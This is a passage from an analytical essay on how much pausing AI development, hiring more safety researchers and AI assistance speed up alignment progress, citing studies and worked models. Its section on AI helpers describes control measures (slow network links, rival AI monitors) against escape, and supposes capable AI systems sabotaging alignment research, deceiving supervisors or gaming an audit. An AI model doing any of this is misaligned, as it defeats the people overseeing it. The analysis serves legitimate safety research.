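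The usual reply is that researchers can make the jump in stages. In *Plan A*, the top-human-level systems would still be fairly close to present ones, so the same imperfect methods might mostly work on them. The systems would stay in guarded data centres in case the methods fail. Alexander accepts that a method for superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard.

The same difficulty limits the windfall. Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after AGI exists but before developers fully scale it up or release it widely. The system that researchers study during the pause would be weaker than the one developers eventually launch, so some of the uncertainty of Phase 1 would remain. How much remains depends on whether new dangers appear gradually as systems improve, or only above a level of capability that nobody can safely study.

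### A short and dangerous window

The most productive period for safety work may be too short to use fully. Bostrom's windfall takes 1.3 years to gain in full, but he estimates that any AI company's lead over its rivals is only a few months. At his rates, a company that spent a 3.6-month lead on safety would remove 30 percent of the risk before others caught up. A national pause would give more time. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A year would be enough to gain most of the windfall if the whole pause came after AGI. The group thinks an international agreement could last for years or decades.

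The world could also become more dangerous just when researchers most want to wait. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, drone swarms and a war over the technology. In the scenario where AGI is already here, if the yearly death rate doubles once AGI is available, the best pause falls from 6.3 to 2.6 years for an 80 percent risk and from 1.3 years to 6.6 months for a 20 percent risk. The Indian Express reports Amodei's warning that, within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

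Critics therefore see hurrying to AGI and then pausing as a reckless way to pursue safety. One of Bostrom's readers compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Bostrom argues against pausing much earlier because people may decide that the early pause was pointless and refuse another one when it would help more.

Waiting for the right moment to slow down has a similar problem. The AI Futures Project is confident that a strong slowdown would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. But it warns that a government might change its mind before then, or that companies might pass more dangerous milestones before everybody agreed that they had reached this one. An early, moderate slowdown would also give regulators practice. When the group wrote this in 2026, its members disagreed about whether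 to begin a strong slowdown immediately, but they all wanted to try a moderate one. Lifland later called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a joint agreement. So someone can believe that later months are worth more and still want to stop early, if they doubt that a late stop will happen.

### Helpers that need aligning themselves

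Using AI systems for alignment research means relying on systems that nobody yet knows how to align. The AI Futures Project worries that sufficiently capable systems could sabotage the research or train the next generation to serve their own goals. Extra AI work would then lower the measured risk while the real risk stayed the same or even rose.

Alexander calls this a bootstraps problem and gives two replies. The first is that systems at the level of top human experts may still be only slightly misaligned, as he thinks present ones are, and people already get useful work out of those. The second is that *Plan A* does not depend on this. It relies mainly on control, which aims to prevent harm even if the systems are hostile. Under the plan, connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a system over the network would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries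 watch everything the system does and report anything suspicious to people. People first use this monitored labour to make the systems more trustworthy, and only then give them the harder parts of alignment.

Guards and slow connections can stop a system from escaping, but they can't show whether its research is any good. A false proof or a subtly flawed training method could pass every security check. Another reader of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* said language models helped only with questions the reader could almost answer already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers first. If AI systems produce 10,000 research results a year and people can reliably check 1,000, doubling the output achieves little until checking improves. Checking is often easier than discovering, though, and AI systems can help with it, especially where a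 computer can verify a proof or an experiment can expose a bad method, but conceptual work offers fewer such checks.

The AI Futures Project considers a safeguard that would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when the systems doing the research could sabotage it. Unless the rule made an exception for safety research, it would also give safety researchers weaker assistants. Any plan of this kind needs a level of capability at which systems can make real progress on alignment but are still too weak to escape or to fool the people who check their work. *Plan A* puts that level near the top of the human range and would keep AI there for about a decade. If systems learn to deceive their supervisors before they can do original alignment research, pausing at any level would leave people to do the hardest part themselves.

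## How much additional researchers speed up progress

Suppose a donor doubled the safety field tomorrow, from 600 researchers to 1,200. The yearly risk-reduction rate r would nearly double on the effort view but barely change on the elapsed-time view. The crowding exponent λ would be close to 1 on the first view and close to 0 on the second. Most figures people cite on this question measure something other than λ.

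### Why a doubled field may not go twice as fast

Crowding, the loss from having many people work at the same time, lowers λ. Solving the easy problems first lowers φ, the exponent for how past discoveries affect present research, which in turn lowers the stock exponent β. If half of the field went on leave, the loss from crowding would shrink at once, but the easy problems would still be solved already.

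Inexperience makes a headcount overstate L, the amount of research labour, but doesn't change either exponent. Suppose the 600 newcomers get half as much done as veterans, and each takes up a tenth of a veteran's time. The veterans then do the work of 540 people and the newcomers add the equivalent of 300 veterans, for a total of 840, so research goes 40 percent faster instead of twice as fast. Someone who counted heads would estimate λ at about 0.5, even though nobody duplicated anyone's work.

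The time needed to train newcomers matters less in a longer delay. If they are fully trained after two years, a two-year delay produces only 70 percent of the work that 1,200 veterans would have done, but a ten-year delay produces 94 percent. Crowding would reduce every year's output equally, and the shortage of easy problems would get worse as the delay went on.

### Moore's law

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as yearly growth divided by the number of researchers. In every industry, product and group of firms it examined, the number of researchers rose while their productivity fell.

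The most striking case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year over roughly four decades. If safety problems got harder at the same pace, the field would have to grow from 600 to about 1,200 people over ten years just to keep r at 9.5 percent.

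But the same record shows a very high return on the extra research effort, even though ideas got much harder to find. Transistor density grew by about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, while the number of researchers grew by 7 percent. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of density.

The 18-fold increase does not show how much of the difficulty came from crowding. In Jones's production function, knowledge grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as the research workforce. A ratio of five fits both a field with no crowding (λ = 1) and φ = 0.8, and a field with heavy crowding (λ = 0.5) and φ = 0.9. Someone who holds the elapsed-time view could even set λ to zero, because density doubled every two years both when the industry had few researchers and when it had 18 times as many, as one would expect if headcount made no difference.

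That last reading is hard to believe, because chip companies paid all those researchers and presumably thought they were getting something in return. But it isn't impossible, because a company racing its rivals may gain a lot from hiring people who add little to the industry's overall progress.

A sudden change in the number of researchers would be more informative than decades of steady growth. If a field doubled overnight, its stock of past discoveries would not change immediately, so any immediate change in the rate of progress would reflect λ, after an allowance for inexperience. The rate over the following years would then give some evidence about φ. When the workforce and the stock of knowledge both grow steadily, their effects are mixed together, and we can estimate only the ratio λ/(1 − φ).

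### Returns in software and elsewhere

Forethought collected estimates, for several kinds of software, of how many times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI compared the computing power needed to train a system of given accuracy with the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much research effort as the one before.

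The table adds two cases from outside software: chips and the whole economy. The figure for chips is the one calculated above. The figure for the whole economy comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assume that research effort grows by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.25 percent. The last two columns give the value of φ that each return implies, depending on how much crowding one assumes.

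| Field | Doublings of output per doubling of effort | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.3 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| Linear programming (a method for allocating resources) | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
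| Transistor density | 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The spread in returns makes a big difference for safety research. The example of the 600 researchers uses a β of 0.5. If safety research had the same return as image recognition, that β would mean that each 1 percent of extra safety knowledge cuts the risk by 0.36 percent. If this effect of knowledge on risk stayed the same but safety research had the return of computer chess, r would fall from 9.5 to about 5 percent a year. With the return of the logic solvers, r would rise to 24 percent.

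Forethought also made a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while measures of the workforce, such as programming jobs and computer science degrees, grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of 4, though Forethought advises particular caution about this figure.

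For AI software as a whole, its best guess is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the estimate for image recognition because several kinds of improvement multiply together, such as better training and better ways of using a trained system, and because AI systems gain new abilities as well as becoming cheaper to run.

Critics object that these estimates cover narrow tasks over short periods. The data for image recognition cover about ten years and those for reinforcement learning only four, and neither task is much like improving a system's general ability to do research. The estimates also have serious methodological problems that are difficult to fix, according to the survey they come from. One reply to the objection about narrowness is that a narrow task may run out of good ideas sooner than a broad one, since there are only so many ways to improve a program that plays checkers. That is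 a fair answer for AI capabilities in general, but it doesn't address the short periods, and a return measured over four years could easily reflect one lucky run of discoveries.

### Effort includes more than people

Software researchers also had far more computing power every year, so crediting all the progress to headcount probably overstates what people achieve on their own. Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where computing hardware stops growing.

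*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader measure of research effort. The growth rate of effort is the sum of the growth rates of the number of researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI research assistants, each weighted by its share of spending. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of this combined effort. Like the simpler ratio, this calculation is valid only if efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily.

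The figures they collect allow a rough estimate of how fast research effort grows. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. An older estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff therefore make up a third of the effort and grow 2.5-fold a year, and chips make up the rest and grow 3.3-fold, combined effort triples every year.

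Estimates of progress in efficiency differ much more. Cunningham and colleagues list one in which the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.0. In another it falls tenfold, which gives 2.1. A third finds progress of only 1.5-fold a year for small models, which gives 0.4. All three describe recent work on language models, yet they imply that doubling effort produces anywhere from about half a doubling of efficiency to about two doublings.

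If salaries are a third of a field's spending, hiring 1 percent more researchers without adding anything else raises combined effort by only about a third of 1 percent. At that weight, doubling the staff would raise effort by 26 percent. Safety research probably needs less computing power per person than work on frontier models, so people should count for more, but effort would still grow more slowly than staff in any field where new recruits have to share the existing equipment. It is unclear how easily people can make up for missing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that a previous attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

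### Estimates of crowding

Economists who study crowding call it the "stepping-on-toes" effect. Published estimates of the effect vary so much that its size is hard to judge. To address this, Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, used a meta-regression. This method pools the results of many studies and checks whether differences in method explain differences in results.

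In an earlier review, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) pooled estimates of the other exponent, φ, which measures how much past discoveries help present research. They concluded that φ is high but below 1, which conflicts with the strongly negative values implied by economy-wide figures. The studies they reviewed may have measured knowledge differently, since a patent can build on earlier patents without raising national productivity much.

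MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 3/4 in their calculation, which draws on work by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68 percent, and a tenfold increase speeds it up 5.6-fold. The value is a sensible middle one, but they chose it for a model of the whole economy, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be right for 600 people who work on AI safety.

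They also credit Trammell with a reason why λ might not be constant. A growing research workforce could first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide. Later recruits would be left with tasks that divide less well, so λ would fall as the field grew. An estimate from a small field would then be too optimistic for a much larger one.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

Assuming a constant λ gives strange results for very large numbers of researchers. With λ = 0.5, hiring a million safety researchers would raise r about 41-fold, to nearly 390 percent a year, and the risk would halve every 65 days. Hardly anyone believes that a million people could coordinate well enough to achieve this, at least with today's methods.

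Trammell, who leads the economics team at Epoch AI, thinks the standard models are wrong to have no upper limit. He contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles all its factories can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. If a research institute doubles its staff and does the same thing twice, it gets two copies of the same paper, and the second is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only to the extent that they can divide the work into different tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results.

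He calls whatever makes this possible, such as better simulators or methods of coordination, "parallelization technology". His proposal is that effective research input is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them together. With N for the raw inputs and B for the largest amount that present technology can put to use, this becomes:

effective research input = min(N, B)

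Trammell's example is the factory mentioned earlier, which makes robots and needs several rounds of improvements to become much more productive. He gives no figures, but invented ones can show how the limit works. Suppose doubling productivity takes five rounds. In each round, engineers compare ten possible changes and keep the best, and the next round builds on it. One engineer needs a week to prepare a change, and testing it occupies the only production line for another week.

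| Engineers | Tests at the same time | Weeks per round | Weeks to double productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 55 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 55 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

A single engineer prepares changes as fast as the line can test them, so hiring nine more saves no time. Buying a simulator that can test ten changes at once also saves no time if one engineer still has to prepare them all. Doing both cuts the time from 55 weeks to 10. After that, adding another 90 engineers saves no more time until somebody finds a way to test more changes at once, split up the preparation, or finish in fewer rounds.

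In the simple form of the proposal, λ is 1 below the ceiling and 0 above it. This could explain why reasonable people disagree so strongly about hiring. Someone who has worked in a field with plenty of equipment and open tasks will have seen every new colleague speed up the work, while someone whose team was already waiting for the production line will have seen new colleagues make no difference.

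The ceiling can also rise. Suppose the safety field can make good use of 900 people today, and better tools and organisation raise that number by 10 percent a year. If the field keeps growing by 21 percent a year, it reaches the ceiling in a little over four years, at about 1,350 people. From then on, useful effort grows by 10 percent a year however fast the field hires. If there is no other crowding and each researcher-year removes a fixed share of the risk, r would reach 37 percent after ten years instead of 64 percent. A field in this position should spend more of its money on tools and coordination and less on recruiting.

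### How safety research differs from these fields

The best evidence on how much extra researchers speed up progress comes from fields like software and chips, where output is easy to measure. Clear measures also make extra researchers more useful, because they can see which methods work and drop the rest. By contrast, two safety teams with rival ideas about how to align a superintelligent system may work for years with no experiment that could settle which is right. The estimates from software and chips are therefore probably too high for at least the more theoretical parts of safety research.

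A shortage of mentors limits progress in the same way as the single production line. If experienced researchers already supervise as many people as they can, additional recruits either wait or work without guidance, which makes them more likely to repeat what others have tried. This limit should rise within a few years as some of today's recruits become supervisors, so it is a bigger problem for a short delay than for a long one.

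Access to models limits some of the work in a similar way. Researchers outside the AI companies can study published models, but they may have little access to the internal workings of the most advanced systems. If a company allows ten outside teams to study an unreleased model, doubling the number of teams that want to study it doesn't increase the number that can. This may be the easiest of these limits to raise, though, because companies or governments could quickly extend access if they decided to.

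The main reason to expect milder crowding is that the field is young and has many untried ideas. How much this matters depends on the number of promising ideas per researcher. Suppose each researcher picks an idea at random, and two researchers who pick the same idea achieve no more than one would alone.

| Promising ideas | Ideas that 600 researchers cover | Ideas that 1,200 researchers cover | Implied λ |
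|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 379 | 519 | 0.45 |
| 6,000 | 571 | 1,088 | 0.93 |

If researchers choose ideas at random and there are ten ideas for every researcher, doubling the number of researchers nearly doubles the number of ideas tried. If there is only one idea per researcher, doubling adds just over a third to the number tried. Real researchers talk to one another and read one another's papers, which reduces duplication, but they also follow fashion, which increases it. For example, conference papers on interpretability vastly outnumber those on control. Ten more researchers would probably add much more to control than to interpretability, so donors can limit duplication to some extent by choosing which area to fund.

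Many of the 6,000 ideas might turn out to be worthless, even in a young field. But that would lower the value of every researcher's work by about the same proportion, so it would not by itself make the second 600 researchers less useful than the first.

Publication counts allow a crude test on safety research itself. Papers from known safety organisations and funders rose 30-fold, while staff grew much less. The change in publishing habits described earlier is the more likely reason, but taken at face value, the figures imply a λ between 1.5 and 2.3, which would mean that each new researcher made everyone else more productive. A better test would need a sudden change in the size of the field and an agreed measure of safety progress, which does not yet exist.

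### A range for the 600-researcher field

Any value of λ for safety research is therefore a judgment based on other fields. A reasonable range is 0.4 to 0.9, with 0.75 as a middle value.

The top of the range applies to a field with many untried ideas, where new researchers arrive with supervisors, equipment and access to models. It stays below 1 because some duplication is almost inevitable. The bottom applies when hiring outpaces growth in supervision, equipment and model access. If crowding alone would give an exponent of 0.75, and people account for only half of the cost of research, then hiring without expanding the other half gives an exponent of about 0.4.

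In the following table, r starts at 9.5 percent. In the first four columns of results, the risk starts at 50 percent and each unit of research removes a fixed share of what remains. In the last column, the field solves its easy problems first. β is 0.5 and applies to cumulative effort after the losses from crowding, which gives a steady rate of βλg.

| λ | r if the field doubles overnight | r after 5 years of 21% growth | r after 10 years of 21% growth | Risk after those 10 years | r if easy problems come first, with 21% growth |
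|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13% | 14% | 20% | 12% | 3.8% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 19% | 40% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 22% | 53% | 4.0% | 8.6% |

Over the first five years, uncertainty about λ matters less than uncertainty about whether the easy problems come first. With λ at 0.75, the rate after five years is 7.1 percent if the easy problems come first and 19 percent if they don't. Across the full range of λ, the 19 percent figure varies only between 14 and 22 percent. Researchers who want to know what a short delay is worth would therefore learn more from evidence on how quickly safety problems get harder than from a precise estimate of λ.

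λ probably varies across the field. Many people can look for flaws in existing models in parallel, but the conceptual work that Soares has in mind may be almost impossible to divide. Suppose a third of present progress comes from work that extra people cannot speed up, and λ is 0.75 for the rest. Doubling the number of researchers then raises r by 45 percent, to about 14 percent a year, as if λ were 0.54 for the whole field.

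This calculation assumes that progress of one kind can make up for a lack of the other. If a safe launch needs both, extra researchers help only until they have finished all the work that can be divided among them. λ could then stay high for years, with every new team producing useful results, and the launch could still have to wait for a few people to complete the theory.

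## How far AI speeds up safety research

The AI multiplier A is the factor by which AI assistance raises the output of a given number of safety researchers. If AI made every part of their work ten times faster, A would be 10. In practice AI speeds up only some parts, and the rest then take up most of the time.

Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − a) + a/s years, so

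A = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With 80 percent of the work automated at tenfold speed, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, and A is about 3.6. Even if AI did its 80 percent instantly, people would still need 0.2 years for the rest, so A could not exceed 5. Making the AI another ten times faster raises A only to 4.8, while automating 90 percent of the work at the original tenfold speed raises it to 5.3.

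The share a is the fraction of research time that the automated work took before automation, which is easy to confuse with other shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a share of code, but writing code is only part of research. If a safety researcher spends 40 percent of her time on code, and AI writes 80 percent of that code ten times faster, then a is 0.32 and A is about 1.4. The Next Web also reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company considers a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

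### Why a single jump in speed fades

The example field has 600 researchers (L) and 3,150 accumulated researcher-years (E), so with β = 0.5 and A = 1, the yearly rate r = βAL/E is 9.5 percent. If A jumps to 3.6 overnight, the researchers do the work of about 2,140 people and r rises to 34 percent. It then falls because E also grows faster, as happens after a sudden expansion of the field. The table assumes that the field keeps growing by 21 percent a year and that the risk starts at 50 percent.

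| AI multiplier | r at the start | r after 1 year | r after 5 years | r after 10 years | Risk after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 19% |
| Jumps to 3.6, then stays there | 34% | 24% | 13% | 11% | 11% |
| Starts at 1, doubles every two years | 9.5% | 13% | 24% | 27% | 5.7% |

The jump is still worth having, because five years with AI help lower the risk as much as ten years without it. In the long run, though, cumulative effort approaches 3.6 times what it would have been without AI, which removes a little under half of the risk that would have remained. After that, progress returns to 9.5 percent a year.

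Only continued growth in A raises r for good. If A grows at a rate h, the yearly rate settles at

r = β(g + h)

Doubling every two years means h = 0.35, which gives about 27 percent. After ten years A would be 32, and by the bottleneck formula people could then be doing at most about 3 percent of the original work, however fast the AI became. The share that only people can do would have to roughly halve every two years.

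The fading depends on the power law. If each researcher-year instead removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, r jumps to 34 percent and then rises with the size of the field. In both cases, A measures future AI assistance relative to today's. Safety researchers already use AI tools, so the 9.5 percent includes whatever those tools contribute.

### The time people spend checking

The basic formula leaves out the time people need to check what AI has done. Suppose that each hour of human work that AI replaces requires c hours of checking. Then

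A = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s + ac)

If AI does 80 percent of the work at ten times the speed and its output needs no checking, the overall speedup A is 3.6 and the yearly rate of progress r rises to 34 percent. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work by hand (c = 0.25), A falls to 2.1 and r rises only to 20 percent. If checking takes as long as doing the work, A is 0.93, so the researchers would have been slightly faster without AI.

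*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an organisation gets much more output to check. It studies a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant pull requests, proposed changes to the company's code that a colleague normally reviews. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

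The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. That increase includes the effect of anything else that changed at the company, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. This gave a gain of 1.46 times. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used the tools more.

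The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent, and the company began approving some changes automatically.

The company therefore kept A high partly by lowering c. The available measures showed no drop in quality, since developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but those measures would not detect slow damage such as code that nobody understands. A software company can take that risk because it can usually repair a faulty feature the next week, whereas safety researchers who skip the checks on a method for controlling a very capable system may not get a chance to correct a mistake.

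He and his colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. The gain was 44 percent in code from 2022 or later. In older code it was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Safety researchers mostly write new code for new experiments, so the higher figure may apply better to them. But it measures how much code people submit, not how much they learn.

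### Claims from inside the AI companies

AI companies have reported much larger gains, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collected. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of about four times. Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues find the upward trend clear but the sizes of the gains hard to interpret.

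People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. One field study found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 19 percent slower. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and considered the company's staff survey weak evidence. It cited the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and METR had found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the chance that AI research speeds up substantially before anyone fully automates it.

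In September 2026, Anthropic released an R&D Automation Index. According to the index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Despite this increase, the company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, A would be only 1.35. Claude would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. The eightfold rise in code is also compatible with these findings. If engineers produced code eight times faster and the company's overall pace less than doubled, writing code was at most 57 percent of the work before. More likely, some of the extra code was also worth less than the code people used to write.

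None of these figures is specific to safety research. A company that builds AI models has a large codebase and many measurable targets, which suits current AI systems. Safety teams at the same company use the same tools, but some work mainly on questions with no measurable target.

### Repairing failures that a benchmark can measure

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents do safety research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that, with very little human help, reduces safety failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

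A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten kinds of failure in small published models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and got a score, then tried to improve that score. The agents could see one another's results and copy one another's code.

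The experimenters scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks so that a method that failed to improve on even one of them scored zero overall. Methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the experimenters kept a further benchmark hidden from them.

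According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

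Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and picking the best favours lucky scores. If all 150 methods closed 50 percent of the gap, and measurement error had a standard deviation of three points, the best would appear to close about 58 percent.

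On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human figure of 20 percent is an average across six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed around two thirds of the gap. A good researcher with one untested idea therefore came fairly close to agents that had made more than 150 attempts.

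The experiment also offers evidence on whether AI work adds to human work or multiplies it. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did equally well, which looks more like addition. But the agents in both groups had read the same research literature written by people, and those decades of published work probably helped. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single test run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent.

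In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same audit used to measure its success, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

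These agents might do one kind of safety work at almost no cost. About a fifth of the safety conference papers counted earlier are about training methods of this kind. If that share roughly matches the share of working time, and AI did all of that work instantly, A would be about 1.24. For A to reach 3.6, AI would have to take over much more of the field, including work that has no score.

### Answering open research questions

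Agents do much worse when they have to decide what counts as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One question, from a paper with authors at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

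Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had told Kirgis and colleagues that they expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so people who know the field well had underestimated the agents' engineering ability. The result agrees with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

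The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment, and one human reviewer described the methodological choices as "bizarre". Both agents began with sensible ideas, much like the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

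Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders also had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way, so the result is unlikely to depend on one model or one set of tools. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, the two experiments suggest that AI can automate a large part of the engineering in safety research, but that people are still needed to choose questions and recognise a good answer.

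A reasonable range for the present multiplier in safety research is 1.2 to 2. The low end is roughly what the field would gain if AI took over only the design of training methods. The high end allows for AI help with engineering throughout, but safety research is unlikely to have sped up more than Anthropic's research as a whole. If the 600 researchers went overnight from no AI help to a multiplier of 1.5, r would jump from 9.5 to 14 percent before gradually falling back.

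### Feedback loops in AI research

Today's multiplier could soon be out of date if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

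In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, raising research effort by 1 percent eventually makes AI training about 1 percent more efficient, which raises the index by about 0.065 points. The loop is self-sustaining if those 0.065 points in turn raise research effort by at least 1 percent, so a full point has to raise it by about 15 percent. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that each point has raised research effort by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

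At 9 percent, each 1 percent increase in effort leads to a further increase of about 0.6 percent, then 0.35 percent and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent including the original 1 percent. The loop therefore more than doubles the effect of new researchers and chips, but the acceleration dies out if companies stop adding them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their inputs are very uncertain and that the loop has been getting stronger, so it could cross the threshold soon.

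A self-sustaining acceleration might help safety research only a little. AI could become extremely good at tasks with a clear score, such as making training cheaper, while improving slowly at tasks that are hard to check. Progress could also come in spurts. If training needs two processes and AI improves only one, that process soon costs almost nothing and the other accounts for nearly all of the total cost, as in the bottleneck formula.

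Chen and colleagues see a similar problem for alignment. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, and measuring how well a fix works would then take many long runs. In that case, the AI multiplier for safety could keep growing, but more slowly than the one for capabilities.

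### Which kind of research speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) forecasts which areas of AI research will be the first to go ten times faster because of AI. In one of its scenarios, capability research reaches tenfold speed in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032. In those two years, capabilities advance as much as they would have in about 20 years at the old pace. In the other scenario, alignment research speeds up first, and researchers solve the main safety problems before they urgently need the solutions.

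The forecast scores ten research areas, five in safety and five in capabilities, from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI can speed up the work more easily. The scores combine the forecaster's judgments with those of three AI models. The following table averages the scores over the five areas in each group.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
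| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Data to train AI on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
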